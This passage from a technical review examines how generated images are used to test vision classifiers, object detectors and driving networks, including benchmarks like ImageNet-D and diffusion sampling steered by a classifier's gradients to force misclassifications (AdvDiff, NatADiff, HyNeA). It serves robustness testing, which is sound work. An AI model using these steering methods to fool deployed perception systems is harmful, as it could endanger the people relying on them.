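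The PromptAttack method starts from a list of attributes and their possible values, which describe the operational design domain. A template turns each combination of values into a prompt. For minivans, the five attributes were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. PromptAttack then uses combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, to pick a smaller set in which every combination of values for any three attributes occurs at least once. For minivans, 1,230 prompts were enough. At 16 images per prompt, the test needed about 20,000 images instead of 300,000.

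If an error depends on at most three attributes, at least one prompt will contain the combination that triggers it. An error that depends on four may go untested. The plan is meant to test a bad combination at least once and, unlike the factorial designs discussed earlier, doesn't balance the tests to separate the attributes' effects.

For each prompt, PromptAttack uses the median of the classifier's confidence in the correct class across all 16 images, so a few images without a minivan have little influence on the result. If most of the images show something else, however, the median is wrong. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that only an outside check, such as a person looking at the images, would reliably reveal this.

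Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's weaknesses, so it is hard to tell whether a search has found the right ones. Metzen and colleagues therefore planted errors in a classifier. CLIP can tell cars from trucks by comparing an image with the texts "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". To make it fail on red vans in forests, they added the texts "an image of a red car", "an image of a car with forest background" and "an image of a van". The lowest of the three similarities became a third score, $\phi_p$, next to those for car and truck. After converting the scores to probabilities, the classifier answers "truck" if

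$$p_{\text{truck}} + p_{\text{planted}} > p_{\text{car}}$$

Using the lowest similarity means that an image has to match all three descriptions before it triggers the error.

Metzen and colleagues planted 20 such errors, one at a time, and had PromptAttack rank the 100 combinations by how badly the classifier did on them. With at least 16 images per combination, the planted combination's rank was close to ideal. Image quality mattered surprisingly little, as five denoising steps were enough, but the choice of generator mattered far more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two later versions. The researchers attribute this to version 1.5 following the prompt more closely and giving the right attribute to the right object.

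This is good evidence that the search works when a weakness matches the listed attributes. But the planted errors were defined in almost the same words as the prompts, and a real weakness may not match any of the listed attributes.

The search found that ordinary ImageNet classifiers can mistake a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, for a snowplow. VGG16 made this mistake on 25 per cent of the images and ConvNeXt-B on 1 per cent. Metzen and colleagues argue that ConvNeXt-B's success indirectly confirms that the images show minivans. For another classifier, ViT-B/16, no single attribute in the description caused the error, but all of them together caused it in 300 of 1,000 images. A separate search over descriptions of people found groups, such as old African men with long hair, for which a classifier labelled up to 25 per cent of the images "ape".

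Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photographs that fitted the minivan description by searching a large web collection with CLIP and checking the results by hand. VGG16 and ResNet-50 each misclassified eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B misclassified six. The sample was small and had no comparison set of ordinary minivans. Still, ConvNeXt-B had an error rate of 1 per cent on the generated images and 38 per cent on the real ones, so a tester who relied on the generated images would have wrongly cleared it.

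### Differences that the prompt did not mention

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) show how a plain prompt can mislead a tester about why a classifier fails. They prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2 per cent of the results as plates. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's are almost always empty, with or without grass. A tester unaware of this difference would naturally blame the grass.

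To separate the two effects, Vendrow and colleagues used a technique called textual inversion, which adds a new word to the generator's vocabulary. For each class $c$, they looked for the word vector $v$ that best helps the generator to denoise that class's training photographs:

$$v_c = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\|e - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, v)\|^2$$

This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, except that the network $\epsilon_\theta$ stays fixed and only the vector changes. The new word then replaces "plate" in the prompt, and the generator draws plates like those in ImageNet.

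With the learned word, accuracy was 90 per cent on plain images of plates and 75 per cent on plates in the grass. It dropped to 6 per cent when the prompt specified empty plates. Vendrow and colleagues supported this explanation by photographing real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass.

The classifier's failure on Stable Diffusion's plates was therefore real, but the missing food caused it. The images were valid and correctly labeled, so a person checking them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The error was in the comparison between the two sets. If the classifier will be used on plates in a kitchen cupboard, the result on empty plates is the more important one, and images generated with a word learned from ImageNet would leave out empty plates unless the tester asked for them.

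Photographs from search engines can mislead in the same way. The plates in Bing's photographs were mostly empty too. Vendrow and colleagues asked paid workers to pick out images that showed a given class or condition, and the workers chose generated images more often than Bing's results. This makes it more plausible that some of the photographs in Wiles and colleagues' larger check didn't fit their descriptions.

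The final step uses CLIP to discard images that lack the object or the requested condition. It kept 92.6 per cent of the plain images, but only 48.3 per cent of those in the rain and 29.9 per cent of those that also had to include a person. Vendrow and colleagues allow for the uneven losses by comparing only classes with at least five remaining images. But within a class, the filter keeps the images in which CLIP most easily recognises the object. Those images are probably easier for other classifiers too, so the measured effect of rain is probably too small.

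### Turning requirements into prompts

In these studies, the expected answer is always the class named in the prompt. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) instead takes both the prompt and the expected answer from a written requirement of the form "if (precondition), then the system shall (postcondition)". The precondition becomes the prompt, and the postcondition becomes a check on the system's output. For example, one rule, also used in SEFAR, forbids accelerating within 10 metres of a vehicle ahead, so the check is whether the acceleration is zero or less.

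The postcondition can accept several outputs as correct. For example, one ImageNet requirement is that the classifier label an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs as a bird, and any of 59 bird labels passes. Such a test can't detect when the classifier confuses two bird species, but it doesn't depend on the generator drawing a particular species.

The driving rule is deliberately weaker than the Virginia law it is based on. The law requires a following distance of more than 10 metres, while the rule only forbids acceleration and does not require braking. Any violation of the rule therefore also violates the law, provided that the image really shows a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead.

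Prompting a general-purpose generator with the precondition didn't work well. Flux, a large open text-to-image model, drew oncoming cars and varied the camera height. Mozumder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Flux with a small set of added weights, using only training images that satisfied the precondition. To find these images, they labelled the training data with terms from a fixed list, such as "in the same lane". For the driving images, a program worked out the terms from a graph of the objects in the scene and their positions. For ImageNet, a vision-language model answered a yes-or-no question about each term.

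They wrote 23 requirements for handwritten digits, faces, animals and driving, and report that the generated tests were realistic and revealed faults.

Fine-tuning brings the generated images closer to the training images of the system under test, which makes a failure harder to attribute to an unfamiliar style. But the generator then learns each scene from those same training images. Many of the digit and face requirements describe combinations found in less than 1 per cent of the data, so the generator, like the system under test, has few examples of them to learn from. The generated driving images also imitate a simulator, because the training images came from one.

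### ImageNet-D

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) built a fixed benchmark from generated images. It paired each of 113 object classes with 547 nuisances, features that shouldn't affect the answer: 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Stable Diffusion generated images from short prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" or "A backpack made of leather".

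These images were easy to classify. The CLIP ViT-L/14 model correctly classified 95.8 per cent of the background images, 94.0 per cent of the texture images and 93.8 per cent of the material images. Its accuracy was 74.6 per cent on ImageNet and 66.9 per cent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. CLIP could apparently recognise an object in a strange place without much difficulty when Stable Diffusion had generated the image, which agrees with the low failure rates on Imagen's plain images.

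To make the benchmark harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only the images that four models all got wrong. These surrogate models stand in for the unknown models that people will test later. Three were versions of CLIP, including the same ViT-L/14, and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. In trials with one to eight surrogates, each added surrogate made the selected images harder for other models, but those after the fourth made little difference.

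Graduate students made a first pass through the selected images, and then ten workers on Mechanical Turk judged each image in a sample. The workers saw the name of the expected object and answered whether they could recognise it in the image and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. A yes to either question was enough to accept the image. Hidden test questions and repeated images identified careless workers, and the remaining answers agreed with the label 91 per cent of the time.

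This task is easier than the classifier's, because a person who already knows that the picture should contain a ladle may recognise one in a strangely painted object that they wouldn't have named unprompted. The 91 per cent figure therefore supports the labels, but it isn't a human score comparable with the models' accuracy.

The finished ImageNet-D benchmark has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background. ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 67.7 per cent on ImageNet to 12.6 per cent on ImageNet-D. ViT-B/16's fell from 72.1 to 12.0 per cent, a drop of 60 percentage points and the largest among the 25 models tested.

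Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models by giving them two answers to choose from, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so LLaVA's score of 49.7 per cent is no better than chance, and its 36.3 per cent on unusual materials is worse. These scores aren't comparable with those of the classifiers, which chose from a long list of classes.

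### What the selection does to the score

An ordinary accuracy is the share of images that a model gets right. On ImageNet-D, the score is the share that it gets right among images on which all four surrogates fail:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{model right} \mid \text{all four surrogates wrong})$$

A model's accuracy on the selected images depends on how many errors it makes and how far they coincide with those of the surrogates. Suppose a single surrogate gets 5,000 images wrong in a pool of 100,000, and those 5,000 are selected. Two new models also get 5,000 wrong each, so they are equally accurate over the whole pool. The first makes its errors independently of the surrogate and gets 95 per cent of the selected images right. The second fails on exactly the same images as the surrogate and gets none of them right.

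CLIP ViT-L/14, an extreme case, classifies about 95 per cent of the full pool correctly but none of ImageNet-D, because images were selected only if it got them wrong. The selection can therefore have drawn on no more than 4 to 6 per cent of the pool. A tester can infer almost nothing from a model's ImageNet-D score about its accuracy on the rest of the pool.

To show how much the selection matters, Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which they applied the same procedure to real ImageNet photographs. They kept the photographs that the surrogates got wrong and tested three other models on them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

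| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

Selection lowers accuracy even more on ordinary photographs than on generated images. Some of those photographs are probably mislabeled, since this kind of selection picks up labeling errors, which the human check removed from ImageNet-D. Even so, selection alone can produce drops of this size, so the benchmark's low scores are not evidence that unusual backgrounds, textures or materials make its images hard.

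Zhang and colleagues instead conclude from the control that generated images are as good as photographs for finding failures that different models share. The figures support this, and a person can see the model's mistake in each image, as when CLIP mistakes a bench in a swimming pool for swimming trunks. The benchmark is useful as a collection of such cases, but the size of the drop means little.

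The selection also complicates comparisons between methods. Four ways of altering training images to make a ResNet-50 more robust helped on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of blurred and noisy photographs. None helped on ImageNet-D, where scores ranged from 8.8 to 10.1 per cent, against 10.2 without them. Zhang and colleagues infer that ImageNet-C doesn't represent real robustness in their setting. But a ResNet-50 was one of the surrogate models used to select the images, and networks of the same design tend to make the same mistakes. Wiles and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the failures they had collected on one ResNet also fooled a second one that differed only in its random starting point. The altered training may therefore have had some benefit that can't be measured on images chosen to fool a ResNet-50.

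A last experiment suggests that part of the difficulty is specific to this kind of generated image. Zhang and colleagues further trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus about 111,000 images, which were either more ImageNet photographs or generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. Accuracy on ImageNet-D reached 27.9 per cent with the generated images and 10.4 per cent with the photographs. On ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, the figures were much closer, at 26.1 and 24.8 per cent. The network may have learned Stable Diffusion's style, or the particular backgrounds and materials in the prompts, but little of the improvement carried over to photographs.

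## Sampling steered towards a classifier's errors

Testers who search over prompts generate images, check which ones the classifier gets wrong, and then choose new prompts. Testers can also use the classifier to steer the generator while it makes an image. The classifier's gradient gives the small change to each pixel that would most increase its confidence in a chosen incorrect class. Adding a small change in this direction at every denoising step makes the classifier more likely to misclassify the finished image. This requires access to the classifier's weights, but testers without that access can use a genetic search over latent vectors, which needs only the classifier's outputs.

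### From Bayes' rule to a wrong answer

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a noisy picture $x_t$ for a class $y$ as $p(x_t \mid y) = p(y \mid x_t)\,p(x_t)/p(y)$. After taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the picture, $p(y)$ drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The score is the gradient of a log-probability density, and it points towards more probable pictures. The denoiser already supplies the first term on the right, since $\nabla \log p(x_t) = -\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-a_t}$. The second term comes from a classifier. Classifier-free guidance later displaced this method.

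A tester wants a picture of class $y$, say a burger, that the tested classifier $f$ assigns to a wrong class $y'$, say banana. Conditioning on both gives

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y, y') = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) + s\,\nabla \log p_f(y' \mid x_t)$$

where $p_f$ is the tested classifier's probability. Bayes' rule itself gives $s = 1$, and a larger $s$ exaggerates the classifier's influence. The first term keeps the picture a burger, and the second pushes it towards whatever $f$ takes for a banana.

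The formula assumes that the true class and the classifier's answer are independent once the picture is known. This holds for a finished image, because the classifier's answer depends only on the image, but it fails for a noisy one. A blur that could still become either a burger or a banana makes both answers plausible, even if the classifier would mistake hardly any finished burgers for bananas. In the early steps, the formula can therefore steer towards images of real bananas.

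### Where to take the gradient, and how far to step

Ordinary classifiers have never trained on noisy pictures, so their gradients on $x_t$ are unreliable. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, use the partly denoised picture anyway, and report that steering has little effect in the early steps. The alternative is to solve the mixing formula for the clean image that the denoiser currently predicts:

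$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

This prediction contains no added noise, but early in sampling it is a poor guess at the final image. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses it but still leaves the classifier out until step 700, counting down from 1,000.

A larger step size $s$ causes more misclassifications but lowers image quality. When Collins and colleagues raised $s$ from 20 to 200 in batches of 50 images, the share that ResNet-50 misclassified rose from 38 to 96 per cent, while FID, the distance from real photographs, worsened from 234 to 319. Both FID values are high partly because the batches were small. In AdvDiff, which scales the gradient differently, $s = 0.7$ worked well on ImageNet and $s = 10$ produced noisy textures.

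### AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser

AdvDiff steers the generator in two ways. The first follows from the fact that each denoising step draws the next picture from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Near $m$, a straight line with slope $g = \nabla \log p_f(y' \mid x)$ approximates the classifier's log-probability. Multiplying the two gives

$$e^{-\|x-m\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}\; e^{\,g\cdot(x-m)} \;\propto\; e^{-\|x-m-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2/2\sigma_t^2}$$

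which is the same Gaussian shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$. AdvDiff therefore draws the next picture as usual and adds $s\,\sigma_t^2\, g$ to it. The shift shrinks towards the end, when little noise remains.

The second term changes the starting noise. AdvDiff generates a complete image, takes the classifier's gradient on it, adds a multiple of this gradient to the initial noise $x_T$, and starts again. It does this five times for ImageNet. The justification for this term is weaker because the derivation approximates the classifier around $x_T = x_0$, even though the starting noise and the finished image have almost nothing in common.

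ResNet-50 misclassified 99.8 per cent of the resulting ImageNet images. Other classifiers had much lower error rates, at 20.5 per cent for ResNet-152, 14.9 for Inception v3 and 17.8 for ViT-B. FID rose only from 12.3 without steering to 16.2. A second version steers sampling away from the true class instead of towards a chosen wrong one. It raised the other three classifiers' error rates to 52.0, 42.7 and 36.0 per cent respectively, but FID worsened to 22.8.

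AdvDiffuser, published by Chen, Gao and colleagues in 2023, applies the perturbation to the predicted clean image. It uses a mask to preserve the regions that matter most to the classifier, which should help keep the object recognisable. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports a success rate of nearly 100 per cent, even against leading classifiers from RobustBench, a ranking of models built to resist attack. Dai and colleagues wrote their own version for comparison. It fooled ResNet-50 on 95.4 per cent of images and the three other classifiers on 18 to 20 per cent, with an FID of 26.8. They did not include it in their human check. *ScoreAdv* (2025), a later variant, also blends a reference image into the picture at each step, so that the result resembles the reference.

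### NatADiff

Collins and colleagues argue that plain adversarial guidance mostly adds an imperceptible pattern to an ordinary generated image. Real photographs often fool classifiers because they contain something associated with the wrong class. In one of their examples, ResNet-50 labels a school bus beside snowbanks a snowplow, much as other classifiers did with the minivans in front of snowy forests.

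NatADiff therefore adds a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". Let $v_y$ be the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the true-class prompt, and $v_{yy'}$ the same difference for the combined prompt. The predicted noise becomes

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{yy'} - s\sqrt{1-a_t}\; g$$

where $\omega$ and $\rho$ are guidance strengths and $\mu$, usually 0.2, sets the share of the combined prompt. To obtain $g$, the method averages the classifier's outputs over transformed copies of the predicted clean image before taking the gradient. Fine patterns rarely survive such transformations, so what remains should be visible features. The sampler also steps back and forth between noise levels, as RePaint does.

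Collins and colleagues compared this with their own version of AdvDiff's guidance, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2,000 images per setting. They chose the wrong class either at random or by taking the one whose name CLIP rated closest to the true class. They used ResNet-50 to steer the sampling in every column.

| | Plain, random class | Plain, similar class | NatADiff, random class | NatADiff, similar class |
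|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 wrong | 99.6% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 99.3% |
| ResNet-50 wrong, answers averaged over altered copies | 35.2% | 65.8% | 85.7% | 96.6% |
| Eight other classifiers wrong, on average | 31.4% | 38.9% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| FID, ordinary ImageNet photographs | 48.9 | 50.2 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| FID, photographs that fool classifiers | 92.4 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 95.9 |

The second row supports their account of plain guidance. When it steered towards a random wrong class, cropping the images, rotating them and removing their colour lowered ResNet-50's error rate to roughly that of classifiers not used in the steering. Most of those failures therefore come from a fine pattern the attack added, and a tester learns nothing from them about burgers or bananas. Most of NatADiff's failures remained after these changes, though its steering had already used similar transformations.

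The transfer figures are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how often the classifiers fail on Stable Diffusion's images without steering. In the runs with different step sizes, ResNet-50 failed at the weakest setting on 38 per cent of the images made to fool it, and the other eight classifiers failed on 26 to 38 per cent. Most of these errors probably have nothing to do with steering, as Stable Diffusion may draw some of the 1,000 classes badly when the prompt contains only their names. If so, the 31.4 per cent for plain guidance may not reflect any transfer, while NatADiff adds 20 to 33 points.

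High transfer can also be a sign of poor image quality. In the study's main comparison of attacks, steering with ViT-H towards random classes gave the highest average success rate across all nine classifiers (73.2 per cent) but also the worst FID against ordinary photographs (88.0). Collins and colleagues attribute the result to visible artefacts that inflated the error rate. The last row of the table only partly supports their claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than those from plain guidance. The claim holds with random classes, but the version that transfers best is slightly further from natural errors than plain guidance.

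### When the classifier is right

When sampling is steered to make a classifier answer "banana" for an image labelled "burger", it can produce a picture of a banana, since that is the easiest way to get that answer. The image keeps the label "burger", so the classifier's correct answer is counted as an error.

In theory, the true-class term prevents this. If the generator modelled burgers exactly, a banana would have zero probability as a burger, and no amount of steering by the classifier could produce one. But the generator's model is approximate, so a large $s$ can outweigh the true-class term.

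Collins and colleagues found this effect when they raised $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5. The average success rate over nine classifiers rose from 52.1 to 69.5 per cent, and the Inception score improved from 26.1 to 32.0. FID improved from 67.7 to 61.7, although it worsened slightly, from 78.9 to 80.1, when measured against photographs that fool classifiers. At the high settings, however, the labels became less accurate, with some images containing both classes and others only the wrong one. FID can improve despite this because it compares sets of images without using their labels, so a realistic image of a banana labelled "burger" can still improve it.

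They chose $\mu = 0.2$ because their own inspection found no such images at that setting. They then showed 60 images to 22 people, who saw the true class in 91 per cent of cases, the wrong class in 7 per cent and neither in 2 per cent. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for changed labels among 50 of AdvDiff's handwritten digits. The participants marked 102 of 1,000 cases as changed, compared with 425 for an earlier GAN-based method. Dai and colleagues did not run this check on ImageNet.

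Keeping the true-class guidance therefore seems to limit changed labels to about one image in ten, which is good enough for some purposes. If 9 per cent of NatADiff's images no longer show the true class, ResNet-50's error rate on the rest is still about 97 per cent. Changed labels could distort the transfer results more, because if an image labelled as another class really shows a banana, every competent classifier will answer "banana" and be marked wrong. ViT-H got 36.8 per cent of the random-class images wrong, against 25.8 per cent with plain guidance. In the worst case, its errors include every image with a changed label, and its error rate on the others is 30.5 per cent. That would remove more than half of NatADiff's lead, assuming that plain guidance changed no labels.

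The 91 per cent figure may also be too favourable. The participants judged only 148 of the 1,000 classes, all easily recognised. NatADiff transfers best when the wrong class is similar to the true one, such as another breed of dog, and untrained people are least able to notice a changed label in those cases. The participants could also choose only the true class, the wrong class or neither. Someone who saw a burger beside a banana probably answered "burger", although a classifier that answered "banana" would have named something in the picture.

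The other reply is to have people relabel the images. Collins and colleagues point out that an attacker could inspect the images and discard the bad ones, and a tester can do the same. This should work for burgers and bananas, but labelling dog breeds takes trained annotators. Testers also need a rule for whether either answer counts as correct when an image shows both classes.

### Adapting the generator itself

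*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, which trains a small addition to the generator for each test image and leaves the sampling steps unchanged. HyNeA attaches a trainable copy of some layers to the frozen diffusion model, as ControlNet does. ControlNet learns from many pairs of images and maps, but HyNeA needs no such data because its control signal is the tested system's own output.

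HyNeA first generates an ordinary image from random noise. It then regenerates the image and calculates a loss on the finished result, which combines the pixel distance from the first version with the distance between the system's output and a chosen wrong answer. HyNeA backpropagates this loss through all the denoising steps to adjust the added layers, and repeats the cycle until the system changes its answer.

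HyNeA needed about 17 to 25 runs of the tested classifier per ImageNet image and about six runs of YOLOv8, an object detector, per driving image. It changed the output every time for three ImageNet classifiers, a classifier of facial attributes and the detector. For the detector, Weissl and colleagues used 50 images and counted only its five most confident detections. The structural similarity between the ImageNet images and their first versions averaged between 0.74 and 0.78, where 1 means identical.

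A failure here means that the system's answer differs from its first answer. Whether the new answer is an error depends on the image's label, and human raters judged that the label was preserved in only 78.7 per cent of cases. That was far better than the 46.3 per cent for a genetic search, but worse than NatADiff's result, despite the penalty on pixel changes. The 78.7 per cent and NatADiff's figure aren't directly comparable. Weissl and colleagues had 20 usable responses, agreement between raters was only fair, and three of the ten classes were species of shark.

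The human check covered only ImageNet, although changed labels could be a greater problem in the other tests. For the portraits, the aim was to reverse the classifier's answer about an attribute such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". Turning up the corners of the mouth barely affects a similarity score, but it can make the classifier's new answer correct. Likewise, a detector is right to stop reporting a distant car that has faded into the road.

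### Repainting only the surroundings

A more direct way to protect the label is to leave the object unchanged. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) started from photographs of a car, a truck or a drone. A segmentation model marked the object, and Stable Diffusion inpainted everything else from prompts for fog, snow, glare or night. At each step, they shifted the noise to increase the detector's loss, without targeting a particular wrong answer.

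They report that 6.58 per cent of the generated images caused a detection failure, but don't give the total number of images. Five out of 76 rounds to this percentage, and 76 is the number of car images in their similarity analysis. If the total was 76, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3 to 15 per cent. But they later wrote captions for 81 failing car images, which at the same rate would require more than 1,200 generated images. They also give no failure rate for the same prompts without steering, so readers can't tell how much the detector's gradient contributed.

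The original car remains in the picture, so a detector that misses it has probably made an error. The other failures are less clearly the detector's fault. In 27 of the 81 images, the detector reported objects that Zarei and colleagues considered absent, often where the generator had painted trees or signs. Some of the new backgrounds contained unnatural objects, and if one of them looked like a vehicle, reporting it may have been reasonable. The detector also commonly called the car a truck when road was visible behind its roof. The cause could be a weakness in the detector or an unnatural join between the car and its new surroundings.

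Zarei and colleagues argue that the failing images are realistic because their similarity to the original photograph didn't differ significantly from that of the other images. But there were perhaps five failures among 76 images, too few to detect anything but a large difference, and similarity to one photograph doesn't measure realism. They don't report having people check the images. More usefully, they found that failures persisted after they changed the car's colour or turned the season to winter, so at least some failures don't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

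### Worst cases and failure rates

A success rate of 99 per cent means that the search nearly always finds a way to fool the classifier. It is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in use, which is

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y(x)\}\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of images the system will meet, $y(x)$ is the correct answer, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Steered images come from a different distribution $q$, which favours errors by design. In principle, a tester can correct for this by weighting each image:

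$$r \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) \neq y(x_i)\}$$

None of these studies calculates such weights. That would require knowing the probability of each image under both distributions, and nobody knows $p$ for real roads. Methods that retry until they succeed make $q$ even harder to work out.

A steered sampler's success rate can be far higher than the classifier's error rate on unsteered images. ResNet-50 mistook about one in 200,000 of Imagen's unsteered crayfish images for a chain-link fence. A steered sampler could aim for that mistake with every image and might succeed nearly every time. Comparing success rates doesn't show which of two classifiers is safer to use, because the one that is easier to fool under steering may make fewer errors on ordinary photographs.

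Steering is therefore better for finding possible weaknesses than for measuring them. Zarei and colleagues noticed that many of the missed cars were in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain. To find out whether fog matters, a tester would have to count the detector's misses on unsteered foggy and clear images, preferably real ones.

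## Driving perception tested on edited camera frames

Tests that use paired edits of a car's recorded camera frames are open-loop. As *Drive&Gen* (2025) explains, the planner in such a test doesn't interact with a changing environment, so its steering and braking don't affect the next frame. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and found that most use generative models to create or transform whole driving scenarios, which usually run in a simulator.

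Editing recorded frames needs no simulator, but the tester can't see what an error would lead to. A car that steers slightly wrong in one frame may correct itself in the next or drift further off course. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites work in which driving models with similar open-loop errors succeeded in 20 to 100 per cent of complex urban scenarios.

### Relations in place of labels

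A recording contains the steering angle that the driver chose, but other angles may have been just as good, and nobody ever drove through the edited scene. Testers therefore use a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. If $S(x)$ is the steering angle for the original frame and $x'$ is the same frame with added fog, the rule could be

$$|S(x') - S(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

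where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. For a pedestrian added to the road, the rule concerns the predicted speed $v$:

$$v(x') < v(x)$$

Neither rule requires the tester to know the correct angle or speed, so neither can show that an output is correct. Suppose the right angle is 5 degrees and the tolerance is 2 degrees. A system that steers 1 degree in both frames satisfies the fog rule, although it is wrong both times. A system can also violate the rule while steering correctly in the fog, if it steers 2 degrees in the clear frame and 5 in the foggy one.

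The rule must also be true of good driving. Fog and snow don't move the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same, but a careful driver slows down. Requiring the same speed in snow would fail a careful system, and requiring a lower speed would fail a car that is already crawling. For snow, one of the two studies below expects a lower speed and the other expects an unchanged output. Both can be right only if the rule expecting unchanged output applies to steering alone.

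### Relations drawn from traffic rules

*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to derive relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Each relation names a road type, a change to the scene and the expected response, which is to slow down, turn left, turn right, or keep the current speed and steering. For example, the rule about stopping at a red light becomes "at an intersection, adding a red light should make the car slow down". Three language models propose relations for each rule, and the program keeps the one that scores best on three yes-or-no questions about its consistency.

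Three testing experts agreed that the relations matched the rules in 93.3 per cent of ratings for Germany and 94.4 per cent for California. They objected to a relation that required slowing down for a new 50 km/h sign, because the car may already be driving below 50. Another relation required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appeared, which is wrong if the car is standing still. AutoMT tries to avoid such cases by having GPT-4o describe the recorded scene and then use this description, along with the measured speed and steering, to select a relation that fits.

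AutoMT adds an object by marking the region to edit with OneFormer, a segmentation network, and inpainting it with the diffusion model FLUX.1-Fill. To change the weather or time of day, it edits the whole frame with InstructPix2Pix. Editing every frame separately would give inconsistent results, so AutoMT edits one image and passes it to VISTA, a video model trained on driving data, which generates a short clip that follows the car's recorded motion. A later model, *RealWeather* (2026), instead changes the weather throughout an existing driving video, and was trained without paired real footage of clear and bad weather.

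The test therefore compares a recorded clip with a generated one. A change in the predicted speed may be caused by the added pedestrian or by VISTA's rendering. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that VISTA may introduce artefacts, but they don't report a run in which it continued an unedited frame. Artefacts could also hide failures, because a blurred clip that happens to lower the predicted speed satisfies any relation that requires slowing down.

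The evaluation covered six networks that predict speed and steering, using 217 recordings from Germany and 167 from California. Nine relations that experts wrote by hand served as a comparison. The table gives percentages, with the violation rates averaged over the six networks. The last row is the second row divided by the first.

| | Germany, AutoMT | Germany, by hand | California, AutoMT | California, by hand |
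|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that passed the automatic validity checks | 40.7 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 38.8 |
| Violations | 19.4 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| Violations as a share of valid clips | 47.7 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 30.8 |

More than half of AutoMT's clips were invalid, mostly because the requested change didn't appear in the picture. For one network, AutoMT's violation rate was 20.55 percentage points higher than that of a weaker automated method, which Liang and colleagues highlight as an increase of up to 20.55 per cent. Compared with the handwritten relations, the increase ranged from 1.1 to 14.3 points.

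The last row assumes that the published violation rates include invalid clips in the total. This seems likely, because 44 per cent of a sample of 118 valid clips violated their relation, far above any published rate. If the assumption is right, AutoMT's advantage in California comes almost entirely from producing more usable clips. In Germany, its relations did expose more violations per valid clip, perhaps because they included harsher changes such as collisions and dust storms.

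Fifteen licensed drivers then judged whether the networks' responses in the 118 clips were reasonable. Their judgements matched the relation's results in 66.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance given the same totals. The drivers considered a third of the violations reasonable, including one in which a network kept its speed after AutoMT added snow. They also objected to some responses that had passed, such as when a red light appeared and a network slowed down, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop. They rated the clips' realism 3.6 out of 5 on average, and complained about blur from VISTA and about trees that FLUX.1-Fill had removed to make room for pedestrians.

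### Slight edits to simulator frames

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) tested DAVE-2, a small network usually trained to predict steering from a camera image. A digital twin is a virtual replica of a system and its surroundings. They edited frames from the Udacity driving simulator, so, as in DILLEMA's driving test, the original images were not photographs.

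One study edited camera frames with Stable Diffusion XL, using partial noising at a strength of 0.2 so that only the last fifth of the denoising process ran. The edits slightly changed the background, added snow or narrowed the lane. For each edit, the tested system's output had to stay within a tolerance of its output on the original frame. A further check compared averages over several frames.

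Zhang and colleagues tested whether violations could warn of a coming crash, using recordings that included 196 crashes. Snow edits gave warning of 71.9 per cent of the crashes, background edits 69.9 per cent and narrower lanes 68.9 per cent. The best earlier method they compared, an autoencoder used to detect signs of unreliable predictions, gave warning of 55.1 per cent. But it raised false alarms in only 6.4 per cent of the uneventful cases, compared with 15.0 to 18.1 per cent for the edits.

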